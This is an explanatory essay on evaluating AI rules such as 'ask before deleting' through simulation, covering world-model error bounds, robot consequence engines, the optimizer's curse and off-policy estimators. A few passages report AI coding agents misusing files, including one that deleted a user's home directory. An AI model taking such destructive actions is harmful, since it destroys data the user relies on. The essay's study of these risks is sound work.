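# How errors in a world model distort judgments of AI rules by their simulated consequences

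## Judging a rule by its simulated consequences

A rule for an AI system is an instruction that determines how the system acts across many situations, such as "ask before deleting anything". Mathematically, a rule is a policy, which maps situations to actions. A developer can judge a rule by deploying a system that follows it and observing the results, but any harm the system causes is then real. The developer can instead simulate the system and judge the rule by the simulated results.

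Specific rules are well suited to being judged by simulation. According to Anthropic's post *Claude new constitution*, they make a model's actions more predictable and testable, although a model can also apply them poorly in situations nobody anticipated. A rule about asking before acting is a good example because it has a clear purpose and a clear drawback. In the April 2025 version of the Model Spec, its public document on how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) gave the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. The October version discusses the same risk and tells the assistant to identify which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent and to ask clarifying questions as appropriate. But questions take up the user's time. Anthropic's constitution for Claude lists both unnecessary check-ins on simple tasks and severe or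 irreversible harm as faults, and it leaves the weighing of the two to judgment, which simulation could help with by estimating how much of each a rule would produce.

### The procedure

The developer begins by stating the rule precisely enough for a program to follow. A rule against deleting files, for example, must specify whether overwriting a file counts as deleting it. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) studied 290 public reports of AI coding agents misusing files. Among the 207 reports with confirmed harm or a working attack, writes were the most common harmful operation (44%), ahead of deletions (39%), so a rule that covered only deletion would miss the larger group.

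Next the developer runs a system that follows the rule inside a world model. A world model is any description that predicts what follows from an action, such as a set of equations, a learned network, a game, or a language model playing the users and tools. The developer scores the outcome of each run. The average score over many runs estimates the rule's value, meaning the expected total of good minus bad outcomes when the system follows it. Finally the developer compares this estimate with the estimate for another rule, or with a fixed threshold, to reach a verdict, such as that rule A beats rule B or that the rule passes.

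Judging a rule by its simulated consequences can fail in the dynamics, the scoring or the number of runs. The dynamics are the world model's account of what follows from an action, such as how often users who see a warning heed it. The scoring rates how bad each outcome is. The number of runs determines how much the average score varies by chance.

Simple bookkeeping separates the dynamics from the number of runs. Let V be the real value of the rule, M the value it would have if the world model were exactly right, and E the average over the simulated runs. Then

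E − V = (E − M) + (M − V).

The difference E − M is sampling error, which comes from too few runs or too little data. It shrinks as the developer adds more, roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of runs. The difference M − V comes from misspecification, meaning the world model is wrong in a way that more runs cannot fix. The equation has no term for scoring errors because V is calculated from the scores as given. If the scores are wrong, even a perfect simulation estimates the wrong quantity.

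Errors in the dynamics are the subject of everything that follows.

### An invented example: act, or ask first

The numbers in this example are invented. An assistant carries out tasks on a user's computer, and 2% of the tasks would destroy data that the user wants to keep. Each accident counts as a loss of 100. Under the rule "act", the assistant proceeds with every task, so the average loss is 0.02 × 100 = 2.0 per task.

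Under the rule "ask first", the assistant describes what it is about to do and waits for approval. The interruption costs 1 per task. When the step is destructive, the user notices and stops it with probability q, so the average loss per task is

1 + 2(1 − q).

Which rule is better now depends on q. Suppose the developer tests "ask first" with a simulated user who reads every request closely and catches 95% of the destructive ones. The average loss is 1.1, and "ask first" is clearly the better rule. If real users are busy and catch 30%, the average loss is 2.4, and "ask first" is the worse rule. The two rules tie at q = 0.5, and below that point the questions add more loss than they prevent.

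More runs with the same simulated user reduce random error but do not correct errors in the simulated user. After 100 simulated tasks under each rule, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is about 1.4. This is larger than the true gap in the simulation, 0.9, so chance could easily put the rules in either order. The standard error falls to about 0.14 after 10,000 tasks and about 0.014 after a million. By then the developer has a precise estimate of 1.1 for a rule whose real average loss is 2.4. The remaining error is 2 × (0.95 − 0.30) = 1.3.

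A change in the scoring produces a different kind of failure. If the lost data were valued at 40 instead of 100, "act" would lose 0.8 per task and "ask first" would lose at least 1, however attentive the user was. Improving the model of the user would then not change the verdict.

The closest evidence on how far a real q might fall short of 0.95 comes from a laboratory study of people reviewing finished code, which is a different activity from approving a deletion. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six Python programming tasks each and a coding agent to do them with. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that passed the automatic checks, and the instructions had warned participants that those checks covered only basic functionality. Participants found and fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases, about 39%. In 34 of the other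 43 cases, they still rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

A catch rate of 39% gives a loss of about 2.2 in the invented formula, slightly worse than acting without asking. That figure is unreliable because the task was different and the catch rate varied widely within the study. The rate was 28% in the first round and 51% in the second, after participants had seen how their earlier solutions turned out. Asking does worse than acting without asking at the first rate and better at the second. Across individual tasks, the rate ranged from 8% to 75%. Recent experience may matter too. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct piece of work came in between, though these are small numbers. A simulated user with one fixed q has none of this variation, so it could be wrong even if its average were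 right.

Users can also switch the questions off. Zhong and colleagues counted user review among the causes in 105 of their 290 reports, and in 80 of those the user had let the agent's actions through automatically. Under automatic approval, a question takes none of the user's time but also prevents no errors, so a rule to ask first has the same effect as a rule to act. These counts can't be used to estimate q, because nobody files a public report about a prompt that worked, but a world model of users would need to include automatic approval.

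The model of the agent can also be wrong. In a July 2026 statement reproduced by Willison (2026), OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux described a handful of cases in which the model GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. Most commonly, the user had given it full access without protective isolation, and it deleted the user's home directory by mistake while trying to set up a temporary directory. An assistant can ask about a deletion only if it recognises that it is deleting something. A simulation in which every command does what the assistant intended would leave out these accidents and make the rule look better than it is.

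### Winfield's consequence engine

The robotics literature has an early working version of this idea. Alan Winfield, a roboticist in Bristol, wanted a robot that could take account of harm to others. In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot*, Winfield explained that he based it on consequences because a simulation can estimate them, whereas it is much harder to see how to build a robot around duties or virtues.

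In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) linked a small wheeled robot to a simulator of the robot and its surroundings, which they called a consequence engine. Every half second, the engine simulated about 30 possible next actions, looking ten seconds ahead, and passed the results on for scoring. In their example, a robot and a person are both heading for a hole, and each gets a danger score from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal). If the robot stands still or turns left, it scores 0 and the person scores 10. If it goes straight ahead, both score 10. If it turns right, it bumps into the person at low speed, and both score 4. If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the selection rule picks an action that is safe for the robot. Otherwise it picks the action that is least unsafe for the person, which in this example is turning right.

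Winfield noted in Robohub's *On internal models, consequence engines and Popperian creatures* (2014) that a "bad" outcome could mean one that was unsafe, unethical or forbidden by a technical standard. The same simulator could work with any of these definitions.

In the trials, a second robot stood in for the person and drove towards a virtual hole that it could not sense. When one robot was in danger, the rescuer intercepted it in every run. The team then put two robots in danger at once, but gave the rescuer no rule for choosing between them because they considered that a matter for ethics, not engineering. Robohub's *Experiments designing an ethical robot* (2014) reports that over 33 of these runs, the rescuer saved one robot in 16, both in 3 and neither in 14, so it saved at least one in about 58% of runs.

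Those 14 failures are odd because the rescuer had time to save one robot. The videos showed it starting towards one robot, switching to the other, and reaching neither in time. The engine re-ran its simulations every half second and sometimes selected a different action. One interpretation is that the world model was wrong about the rescuer itself, because each simulation assumed that the rescuer would complete a candidate action, when it might abandon that action half a second later.

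The model also had a fixed map, so the rescuer could not respond to changes in its surroundings. It assumed that the other robots would continue in a straight line at their present speed, which they did not quite do. Frequent re-simulation corrected this second error, since the forecast improved as the rescuer got closer. *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind* (Winfield, 2018) describes the same error and correction in a later trial, where two robots, each with its own consequence engine, approached each other like pedestrians. In four of five runs they passed without trouble. In the other, both turned into each other's path at the same moment because each engine had predicted that the other robot would go straight on. Within a few more cycles, they passed safely.

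Judging a rule differs from judging an action because the process has no built-in way to correct errors using new observations. The consequence engine chose one action at a time and received new observations of the world every half second. Once a developer approves "ask first" based on a simulation, the rule keeps applying to new tasks, for users who may be nothing like the simulated one.

### Rankings and thresholds

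A verdict can rank one rule above another, or it can use a threshold to judge whether a rule is good enough. A later robot, described in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2017), used both methods to judge actions. Its Simulation Module handled the dynamics, and a separate Evaluation Module did the scoring. The Evaluation Module first applied a threshold, counting the robot's own safety and any orders towards the score only if the person's predicted safety was above 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. It then ranked the actions and enforced the best one only if it scored at least 0.2 higher than the next best.

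The same error in the dynamics can make a threshold verdict wrong and leave a ranking unchanged, or the reverse. In the invented example, the simulated catch rate q was 0.95. The table gives the correct verdicts on "ask first" for that rate and two lower ones.

| Real q | Average loss | Better than "act" (2.0)? | Within a limit of 1.5? | Within a limit of 2.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1.1 | yes | yes | yes |
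| 0.60 | 1.8 | yes | no | yes |
| 0.30 | 2.4 | no | no | yes |

If real users catch 60%, the simulation correctly ranks "ask first" as the better rule but incorrectly shows it meeting a loss limit of 1.5. If they catch 30%, the ranking is wrong too. This is a rank reversal, where the simulation puts two rules in the opposite order from reality. A developer who only needed the loss to stay within 2.5 would still have reached the correct verdict.

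An error that adds the same amount to both rules' losses leaves their ranking unchanged, but it can still change whether a rule meets a threshold. Suppose the simulation leaves out tool failures that add 0.5 to the loss per task under either rule. The real losses are then 2.5 for "act" and 1.6 for "ask first", even with the attentive user. "Ask first" still ranks better, but it no longer meets the limit of 1.5. A threshold judgment can be wrong if the error in the rule's value is larger than its margin, and a ranking can be wrong if the errors in the two values differ by more than the simulated gap. Error bounds are meant to cap these quantities in advance, and a developer who cannot cap them has to choose under uncertainty.

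A required lead, like the 0.2 that Vanderelst and Winfield used, offers some protection. They introduced it to stop noise from making the robot switch between actions, and a small lead may be enough for that. Misspecification can require a much larger one. The error in q contributed 1.3 to the simulated lead of "ask first", which was 0.9, so only a required lead of more than 0.9 would have prevented the verdict.

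## Mathematical bounds on the error

A developer who knows how wrong a world model can be at a single step can calculate how wrong a rule's simulated value can be over a whole task. The calculation uses a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of repeated choice. At each step, the system takes an action and receives a reward, and the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. For a computer assistant, the state might consist of the files on the disk and the conversation so far.

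The value of a rule is its expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less: a reward t steps from now is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. We can also interpret γ as the chance that the task continues after each step, so that tasks last 10 steps on average when γ = 0.9 and 100 when γ = 0.99. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, no value can exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 for the shorter tasks and 100 for the longer ones. Higher values are better here, whereas the ask-or-act example counted losses.

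### The exact error for one rule

Suppose the simulation gets every reward right and only the transitions wrong. For a fixed rule, let P be the table of real probabilities of moving from each state to each other state, and let P̂ be the same table in the world model. Let r list the reward in each state, V the real value of starting there, and V̂ the simulated value after unlimited runs, which the earlier bookkeeping called M. The value of a state is its reward plus the discounted value of whatever comes next:

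V = r + γPV and V̂ = r + γP̂V̂.

Subtracting removes r. Adding and subtracting γP̂V then gives

V − V̂ = γ(P − P̂)V + γP̂(V − V̂).

The unknown V − V̂ appears on both sides. Collecting it on the left, with I as the identity matrix, gives

V − V̂ = γ(I − γP̂)⁻¹(P − P̂)V.

In *Sample Complexity with a Generative Model*, Jamieson proves the same identity in three lines of matrix algebra. The identity is exact, however large the error.

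The factor (P − P̂)V is the one-step error. For each state, it is the average real value V of the next state under the real probabilities, minus the average of V under the simulated ones. The factor (I − γP̂)⁻¹ equals I + γP̂ + γ²P̂² + …, and its entries give how often the rule visits each state in the simulation, with later visits discounted. The total error is γ times the sum, over all states, of the one-step error multiplied by these discounted visits.

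An error in the world model has no effect on a rule's estimated value if it occurs only in states the rule never reaches, or if it only confuses states of equal value. For example, a simulated user might always answer "yes" where the real user always answers "go ahead". The two sets of probabilities then have no overlap, but the rule's estimated value is unaffected if both replies lead to the same action. *Dual-Frontier* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that a model can have the largest possible transition error and still give every rule its exact value, and that an arbitrarily small transition error can reverse the ranking of two nearly tied actions.

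In an invented example, an assistant earns 1 per step while the user's files are intact and 0 per step after losing them. In reality it loses them with probability 1% at each step, but in the simulation it never does. With γ = 0.99, the simulated value is 100 and the real value is 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.99), or about 50.25. The one-step error in the "intact" state is the real expected value of the next state minus the simulated one, 0.99 × 50.25 − 50.25, or about −0.5025. The simulation makes 100 discounted visits to that state, so the full error is γ × 100 × (−0.5025), or about −49.75. The identity accounts for the loss even though the simulation never visits the "lost" state, because it includes the error at the step where the real and simulated paths separate.

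The real and simulated worlds can also swap roles in the derivation, which gives

V − V̂ = γ(I − γP)⁻¹(P − P̂)V̂.

This form uses real visits and simulated values. A developer can compute V̂ but needs real data to know the visits. In the original form, the simulation supplies the visits, but V is unknown. Both forms also require P, so a developer who could evaluate either one exactly would not need the simulation.

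### Bounds from the size of the transition error

A developer may still be able to limit how far P̂ is from P. The usual measure is the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences between the real and simulated probabilities over all possible next states. In the lost-files example, the L1 distance is 0.02, which means that 1% of the probability is on the wrong states, since the sum counts it once where it is missing and once where it is extra.

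Let ε be the largest L1 distance in any state. The simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002 in work on exploration, states that with correct rewards between 0 and 1

|V − V̂| ≤ γε / (2(1 − γ)²).

The bound contains the square of 1/(1 − γ) because this factor is both the largest possible value and the approximate number of steps at which errors can occur. Misplacing ε/2 of the probability at one step changes the estimated value by at most ε/2 times 1/(1 − γ), and this can happen at each of about 1/(1 − γ) steps.

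Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, replaced this with a smaller bound:

|V − V̂| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε/2)).

The table compares the two for ε = 0.02.

| γ | Largest possible value | Older bound | Tight bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 9,990 | 909 |

In the last row, the older bound is almost ten times the largest error that could occur. Its proof adds a new error of ε/2 at each step to the error carried forward. This assumes that the model can misplace another 1% of the total probability at every step, which would add up to an impossible 200% after 200 steps.

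Lobel and Parr instead track the overlap, the share of probability on which the real and simulated worlds still agree. Each step preserves at least 99% of the remaining overlap, and probability that is already misplaced can't be misplaced again. After 100 steps, the overlap is at least 37%, so the model has misplaced at most 63% of the probability. After 200 steps, it has misplaced at most 87%.

The lost-files example reaches the tight bound exactly, so no smaller bound is possible from ε and γ alone. The older formula is the best straight-line approximation to the tight bound for small errors, which is why the two nearly agree at γ = 0.9. *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) still states the lemma in the older form. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) takes the tightness result as a reason to change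 how developers train simulators, since further analysis of the same gap would gain little.

Long tasks require a very accurate model. Under the tight formula, keeping the error below 1 out of 100 at γ = 0.99 requires an ε of about 0.0002, which means the model can misplace only one part in 10,000 of the probability at each step.

Many tests of AI systems have a fixed number of steps and no discount. For H steps with rewards between 0 and 1, Zhu and colleagues bound the error in total reward at H(H − 1)/2 times the probability misplaced at each step. With 20 steps and 1% misplaced at each, the total could be off by up to 1.9 out of 20. If the only reward is a score between 0 and 1 at the end, *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) bounds the error from the simulation at H times the misplaced probability, which is 0.2 out of 1. As a share of the maximum reward, the bound is larger for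 the end score (20% against 9.5%), because that score comes after the errors of all 20 steps have built up.

### Other ways to measure the model's error

L1 distance does not measure how far apart two outcomes are. If a robot's real hand stops at one point and its simulated hand stops a millimetre away, the two distributions do not overlap, so the L1 distance is 2, the maximum. Wasserstein distance avoids this problem by measuring how far probability would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. The lecture notes *Model approximation* (2024) apply it to a shop that sets its stock levels using the wrong distribution of demand. The bound on the shop's loss is proportional to the Wasserstein distance between real and assumed demand, so a forecast that is wrong by a few units gives a small bound.

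Bounds of this kind assume that nearby states have similar values and that small differences between states don't grow too quickly. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) derives one for worlds without randomness, on the condition that any gap between the real and simulated trajectories grows more slowly than the discount shrinks it. These smoothness conditions may suit a robot arm moving through open space, but they suit file operations badly because one wrong character in a file path can make a command delete a home directory instead of clearing a temporary folder.

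The lecture notes also bound the error without measuring distances between distributions. A developer finds the largest one-step error that the simulated values V̂ produce in any state and multiplies it by 1/(1 − γ). This bound excludes errors that only confuse equally good states, which an L1 bound would count in full.

A more basic restriction is that the classic lemma covers only rules that depend on the current state alone, whereas an assistant may act on something the user wrote an hour ago. One can include the whole history in the state, as in the example at the start. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) instead proves a version of the lemma for rules that depend directly on the history, and it covers errors in transitions and rewards together.

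### From values to verdicts

Suppose a bound guarantees that each rule's simulated value is within B of its real value. If a rule's simulated value clears a threshold by more than B, its real value also clears it. Guaranteeing the order of two rules requires a simulated gap of more than 2B, because the simulation might overrate the apparent winner by B and underrate the loser by B. If the two rules have different bounds, the gap must exceed the sum of those bounds.

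Zhu and colleagues show with a small example that the factor of two is necessary. Two actions have true values of 2β and 0, and the model gives both a value of β, so each estimate is wrong by β. If the tie-break selects the worse action, the loss is 2β.

With the tight bounds for ε = 0.02, the simulated gap between two rules would have to exceed 1.65 out of 10 at γ = 0.9 to guarantee their ranking, a gap that two quite different rules might have. At γ = 0.99 it would have to exceed 99.5 out of 100. So if a model misplaces 1% of the probability per step, the bounds can guarantee almost no rankings over tasks of about 100 steps. A ranking that fails the condition may still be correct, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

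The 2B condition assumes that the two errors point in opposite directions. Write e for the real value of a rule minus its simulated value. For rules A and B,

real gap − simulated gap = e(A) − e(B),

so any error that both rules share drops out. Ariq and Ahmad (2026), in *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right*, turn this into a bound. They split each rule's one-step error into a part common to both rules and a part specific to that rule. The error in the gap is then at most

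(a + b + u × d) / (1 − γ),

where a and b are the largest rule-specific parts, u is the range of the common part across states and actions, and d measures how differently the two rules distribute their time, from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap.

Suppose the one-step errors are entirely common to both rules and lie between 0 and 0.05, and the rules differ in where they spend 10% of their time. At γ = 0.99, each value could be off by 5, so the 2B condition would require a gap of more than 10, while the relative bound would require a gap of only 0.5.

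Two versions of a rule that differ in one detail may benefit from this. "Act" and "ask first" don't, because the simulated user's attentiveness q affects only "ask first", so the whole error of 1.3 in that example ends up in the estimated difference between the two rules. The same problem is likely whenever only one of the two rules relies on human review, since the world model's errors about reviewers then affect only that rule's estimate.

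Ariq and Ahmad tested how much of the model's error cancels when two policies are compared. They trained 45 control policies for each of two simulated robots, a running "cheetah" and a walking figure, and fitted a learned world model to 500,000 recorded transitions per robot. They treated the physics simulator as reality. The learned model ranked about 98% of the cheetah pairs and 90% of the walker pairs correctly. For walker policies from the same training run, the error in the predicted gap between two policies was 11% of their separate errors combined. For cheetah policies from the same run, it was 67%. Cheetah errors cancelled slightly more between policies from different runs, so similarity between two rules doesn't reliably indicate how much of their error they share.

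### The optimizer's curse

Choosing the highest-scoring of many rules adds an error even if the simulation has no overall bias. If 100 rules are equally good in reality, the highest-scoring rule is probably one that the simulation overrates. If the errors are also independent and normally distributed, that rule's score exceeds its real value by about 2.5 standard deviations of the error on average. With a standard deviation of 0.4, the chosen rule would look better than it is by about 1.0.

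*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named the effect. *What Causes Post-Decision Disappointment* (Vilkkumaa and Liesiö, 2022) calculates the overrating for smaller numbers of equally good options as 0.56 standard deviations for two, 1.03 for four and 1.74 for fifteen. It also proves that if the estimates are unbiased and there is any chance of picking the wrong option, the winner is overrated on average, whatever the distribution of the errors.

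Real differences in value between the options weaken the optimizer's curse, though less than Smith and Winkler first reported. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) fixes a mistake in their original simulation. When three options are equally good, the chosen one is overrated by 0.85 standard deviations. When their true values are one standard deviation apart, the corrected figure is 0.54 instead of 0.22, and the best option is chosen 73% of the time. The overrating falls close to zero (0.07) only when the values are three standard deviations apart.

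The effect can be large in real decisions. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö studied 5,610 choices between alternatives for transport infrastructure projects. In total, the chosen alternatives cost $2.77 billion more than estimated. They attribute only about 24% of this overrun to estimates that were systematically too low, and the rest to repeatedly choosing the alternative with the lowest estimated cost.

Misspecification gives each rule its own error, so selection favors overrated rules even after a million runs. Errors shared by all the rules do not contribute, because they shift every score equally. If the errors have equal variance and a correlation of ρ between any two rules, the overrating is multiplied by √(1 − ρ) relative to independent errors. A correlation of 0.75 would halve the 2.5 standard deviations to about 1.25. A search over many varied rule sets tends to increase the overrating, because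 it has more candidates and their errors have less in common.

In Ariq and Ahmad's robot experiments, enlarging the pool of candidate policies had mixed effects. As the pool grew from 8 to 32, the gap in real performance between the policy with the best simulated score and the truly best policy rose from 0.047 to 0.083 on a normalised scale for the walker. For the cheetah, the gap was tiny and shrank. Ariq and Ahmad also trained ten policies per robot further against the fixed world model. Real returns fell by an average of 22.4 for the cheetah and 28.5 for the walker, while predicted returns fell by only 4.6 and 17.5. The model therefore overestimated the policies more after the extra training than before, although predicted returns did not rise, as one might expect them to when a policy exploits its model.

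Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian correction that treats each score as noisy evidence and pulls it towards the value expected of a typical rule, with a stronger pull on noisier scores. Suppose typical rules have an average value of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A rule that scores 2.0 with an error of standard deviation 1 is corrected to 1.0. A rule that scores 1.5 with an error of standard deviation 0.5 is corrected to 1.2, so the correction reverses their order. If every score is equally noisy, the order stays the same, but the top rule may fall below a threshold it had passed. The method requires an estimate of how large the model's errors usually are, which a worst-case bound does not provide.

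### Typical size and direction

A bound on the absolute error |V − V̂| doesn't show whether the simulation overrates or underrates the rule. With ε = 0.02 and γ = 0.99, the simulated value is 49.7 too high if the real assistant loses the files 1% of the time and the simulated one never does. It is 49.7 too low if the simulated assistant loses them 1% of the time and the real one never does. If the misplaced 1% of probability goes to an equally good state, the error is zero. All three cases have the same ε and the same bound.

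The typical error could be far below the maximum. Suppose a rule divides 100 visits evenly among 100 states, and the one-step errors all have the same size but independent, random signs. The errors partly cancel, so their total has a standard deviation of one tenth of the maximum. Independence is doubtful for simulated people, because a model that makes users too attentive in one situation probably makes them too attentive in most, and errors with the same sign don't cancel.

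Guarantees can also be too conservative to show which policy is better. Ariq and Ahmad built intervals around the gaps between policies using up to eight audits, which took 64 new episodes in the environment. The intervals contained the true gap more than 99% of the time. But even with all eight audits, they were narrow enough to certify a winner in only 13% of the cheetah selections and none of the walker selections, although the world model's rankings were mostly right.

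Every L1 bound also takes ε as given. Because ε is the largest error in any state, one badly modelled state can make the bound useless even if the rule rarely reaches it. Weighting the errors by how often the rule visits each state solves that problem, but it requires data on where the new rule leads, which records from an old rule may not contain. *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a shop that always places the same order and sells out, so it doesn't learn whether a larger order would have sold too. If demand changes only at the larger order size, the shop's sales data can't reveal the change, and the loss from keeping the old policy grows with the square of the number of periods.

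## Estimates from data gathered under another rule

An AI system in use leaves records of what it did and how things turned out. Off-policy evaluation uses records gathered under one rule to estimate the value of another. It can use the records to build a world model or make the estimate without one.

In the simplest case, each task involves a single decision. A log holds n tasks, and record i gives the situation xᵢ, the action aᵢ and the outcome rᵢ. Outcomes can be rewards or losses, and the ask-or-act examples below use losses. Let old(a|x) be the probability that the old rule took action a in situation x, let new(a|x) be the probability that the new rule would take it, and let f(x, a) be the real average outcome of that action in that situation. The new rule's value is the sum of new(a|x) f(x, a) over all actions, averaged over situations. This value is hard to estimate because each record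 contains only the outcome of the action the old rule took.

### The direct method and importance sampling

The direct method fits a model f̂ of the outcomes to the log and then applies the new rule inside it:

DM = (1/n) Σᵢ Σₐ new(a|xᵢ) f̂(xᵢ, a).

For a task with many steps, the developer also fits the transition probabilities and runs the new rule in the fitted model. The direct method is therefore a simulation whose world model comes from logs, so the error bounds for misspecified models apply to it unchanged.

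Importance sampling needs no model of outcomes. It multiplies each logged outcome by a weight, which is how many times likelier the new rule makes the logged action:

IS = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢrᵢ, where wᵢ = new(aᵢ|xᵢ) / old(aᵢ|xᵢ).

Suppose the old rule tossed a coin between acting and asking, and the new rule always asks. Tasks where the assistant asked get a weight of 2 and the others get 0, so the asked half stands in for the whole log. The estimate is correct on average because the old probabilities cancel:

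Σₐ old(a|x) × [new(a|x) / old(a|x)] × f(x, a) = Σₐ new(a|x) f(x, a).

The cancellation works only if the developer has the correct probabilities for the old rule's actions and the old rule had some chance of taking every action the new rule takes.

Zhu (2026) explains the typical weakness of each method in *From Weighting to Modeling*. The direct method can be badly biased if the outcome model is wrong. Importance sampling can have a very large variance if the two rules behave differently, because a few records with large weights then dominate the average.

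### The doubly robust estimator

The doubly robust estimator starts from the model's prediction and uses the weighted log to correct it:

DR = (1/n) Σᵢ [ Σₐ new(a|xᵢ) f̂(xᵢ, a) + wᵢ(rᵢ − f̂(xᵢ, aᵢ)) ].

The first term is the direct method. The second term is importance sampling applied to the model's mistakes instead of to the outcomes themselves.

To find the bias, suppose the developer assumes the old probabilities were âld(a|x) when they were really old(a|x), and treat f̂ as fixed in advance. In situation x, the estimator's average is

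Σₐ new(a|x) f̂(x, a) + Σₐ old(a|x) × [new(a|x) / âld(a|x)] × [f(x, a) − f̂(x, a)].

Subtracting the true value, Σₐ new(a|x) f(x, a), leaves

bias = Σₐ new(a|x) × [old(a|x) / âld(a|x) − 1] × [f(x, a) − f̂(x, a)].

The first bracket is the error in the weights and the second is the error in the model. If either is zero for every action, the product is zero and the estimator is unbiased. If both the weights and the model are wrong, their errors multiply, so two small errors give a very small bias, but a large error in the weights can magnify the model's error.

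The ask-or-act example shows both outcomes. Real users catch 30% of destructive steps, so "ask first" really loses 2.4 per task. The developer's model, which is built for attentive users, predicts a loss of 1.1. Under the old rule, the AI asked in a random half of tasks. The table gives the average estimate for various probabilities of asking that the developer might assume.

| Assumed probability (really 0.5) | Direct method | Importance sampling | Doubly robust |
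|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.10 | 1.50 | 1.91 |
| 0.5 | 1.10 | 2.40 | 2.40 |
| 0.4 | 1.10 | 3.00 | 2.73 |
| 0.2 | 1.10 | 6.00 | 4.35 |

If the assumed probability of asking is correct, using the log removes the model's error completely. If the assumed probability is 0.8, the doubly robust estimate is the closest of the three, but it is still below the loss of 2.0 from "act", so it ranks the rules wrongly. If the assumed probability is 0.2, the doubly robust estimate is further from the truth than the uncorrected model's estimate. In this example, that happens whenever the real probability of asking is more than double the assumed one.

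*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) tested the three methods on simulated records with a known true answer. Each record had two features, a choice between two actions, and an outcome in which the benefit of the second action depended on the first feature. The correct outcome model included this dependence, and the misspecified model left it out. The weights were correct in both cases. The results below come from 20 repetitions with 1,000 records each. Root-mean-square error (RMSE) combines bias with random scatter.

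| Method | Bias, correct model | RMSE, correct model | Bias, misspecified model | RMSE, misspecified model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct method | −0.001 | 0.056 | −0.072 | 0.093 |
| Importance sampling | +0.017 | 0.099 | +0.017 | 0.099 |
| Doubly robust | +0.003 | 0.065 | +0.002 | 0.076 |

The doubly robust estimator removed the bias caused by the misspecified model, but its estimates scattered slightly more when the model was correct. Importance sampling's bias of +0.017 is within the noise of 20 repetitions. Even the misspecified direct method had a slightly lower RMSE than importance sampling at this sample size, but its bias doesn't shrink with more records. If the scatter of both methods falls with the square root of the number of records, importance sampling has the lower RMSE above about 1,200 records.

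### Long tasks

In a task with several steps, a record's weight is the product of the ratios at every step. If the old rule chose between two actions with equal probability at each of 20 steps, and the new rule always takes a particular one, a record that matches the new rule throughout has a ratio of 2 at each step. Its weight is 2²⁰, or 1,048,576. About one record in a million matches, so a log of 10,000 tasks most likely contains no match, and importance sampling then gives an estimate of zero. If the log contains one match, the estimate is about 105 times that task's outcome.

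Rawat gives a small version with twelve records of four steps each, in which the old rule keeps or replaces an engine at random. Only one record follows the new rule to the end. It has a weight of 16 and supplies the entire estimate, 2.97, when the true value is 2.05. An outcome at step 2 doesn't depend on choices at steps 3 and 4, so its weight can omit the later ratios. Weighting each step this way gives an estimate of 1.84.

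The log may also not show how unreliable the weights are. In another of Rawat's simulations, a programme decides at each step whether to send a counsellor to a family, whose condition is at one of five levels. The exact variance of the weights is 256 for 16 steps, about 73,000 for 32 and 5.8 billion for 64. When Rawat estimated the variance from 100,000 simulated families, the estimate for 64 steps was lower than the estimate for 32. The records that account for most of the variance are so rare that even a sample of that size misses them.

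Rawat used the same programme to test what happens when the model, the weights or both are wrong. The table shows results over 500 repetitions, each with 500 records of 16 steps. The importance sampling results use the per-step version.

| Method | Outcome model | Weights | Bias | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct method | correct | not used | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| Direct method | wrong | not used | +0.38 | 0.41 |
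| Importance sampling | not used | correct | −0.06 | 1.14 |
| Importance sampling | not used | wrong | +79.12 | 86.68 |
| Doubly robust | correct | correct | −0.03 | 0.76 |
| Doubly robust | wrong | correct | −0.02 | 0.78 |
| Doubly robust | correct | wrong | +0.08 | 6.42 |
| Doubly robust | wrong | wrong | +1.71 | 7.86 |

The biases match the algebra. The doubly robust estimator has no detectable bias unless both parts are wrong. But even when both are correct, its RMSE is 0.76, compared with 0.41 for a direct method with a wrong model. A developer has one log, not 500, so an unbiased estimator is of little use if a single estimate is usually far off. The comparison depends on how wrong Rawat made the model. A longer log would favour the doubly robust estimator, which would need roughly four times as many records for its error to fall to the size of the direct method's bias.

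One way to restrain the weights is to cap them, which introduces some bias. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) caps them at 50, which affected at most 0.29% of them. It also evaluates each turn of the conversation separately and does not claim to give an unbiased estimate of long-run value. If the ratio were 2 at every step, the weight for a whole conversation would exceed 50 at the sixth step.

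Another approach weights each record by how much more often the new rule reaches its current state than the old rule does, and ignores the path that led there. In the counselling simulation, the variance of these state weights at 64 steps is about 6, compared with 5.8 billion for the full products. The variance falls this much because the simulation has only five states. If the state has to include a user's whole conversation with an assistant, almost every state occurs only once, and the approach no longer reduces the variance.

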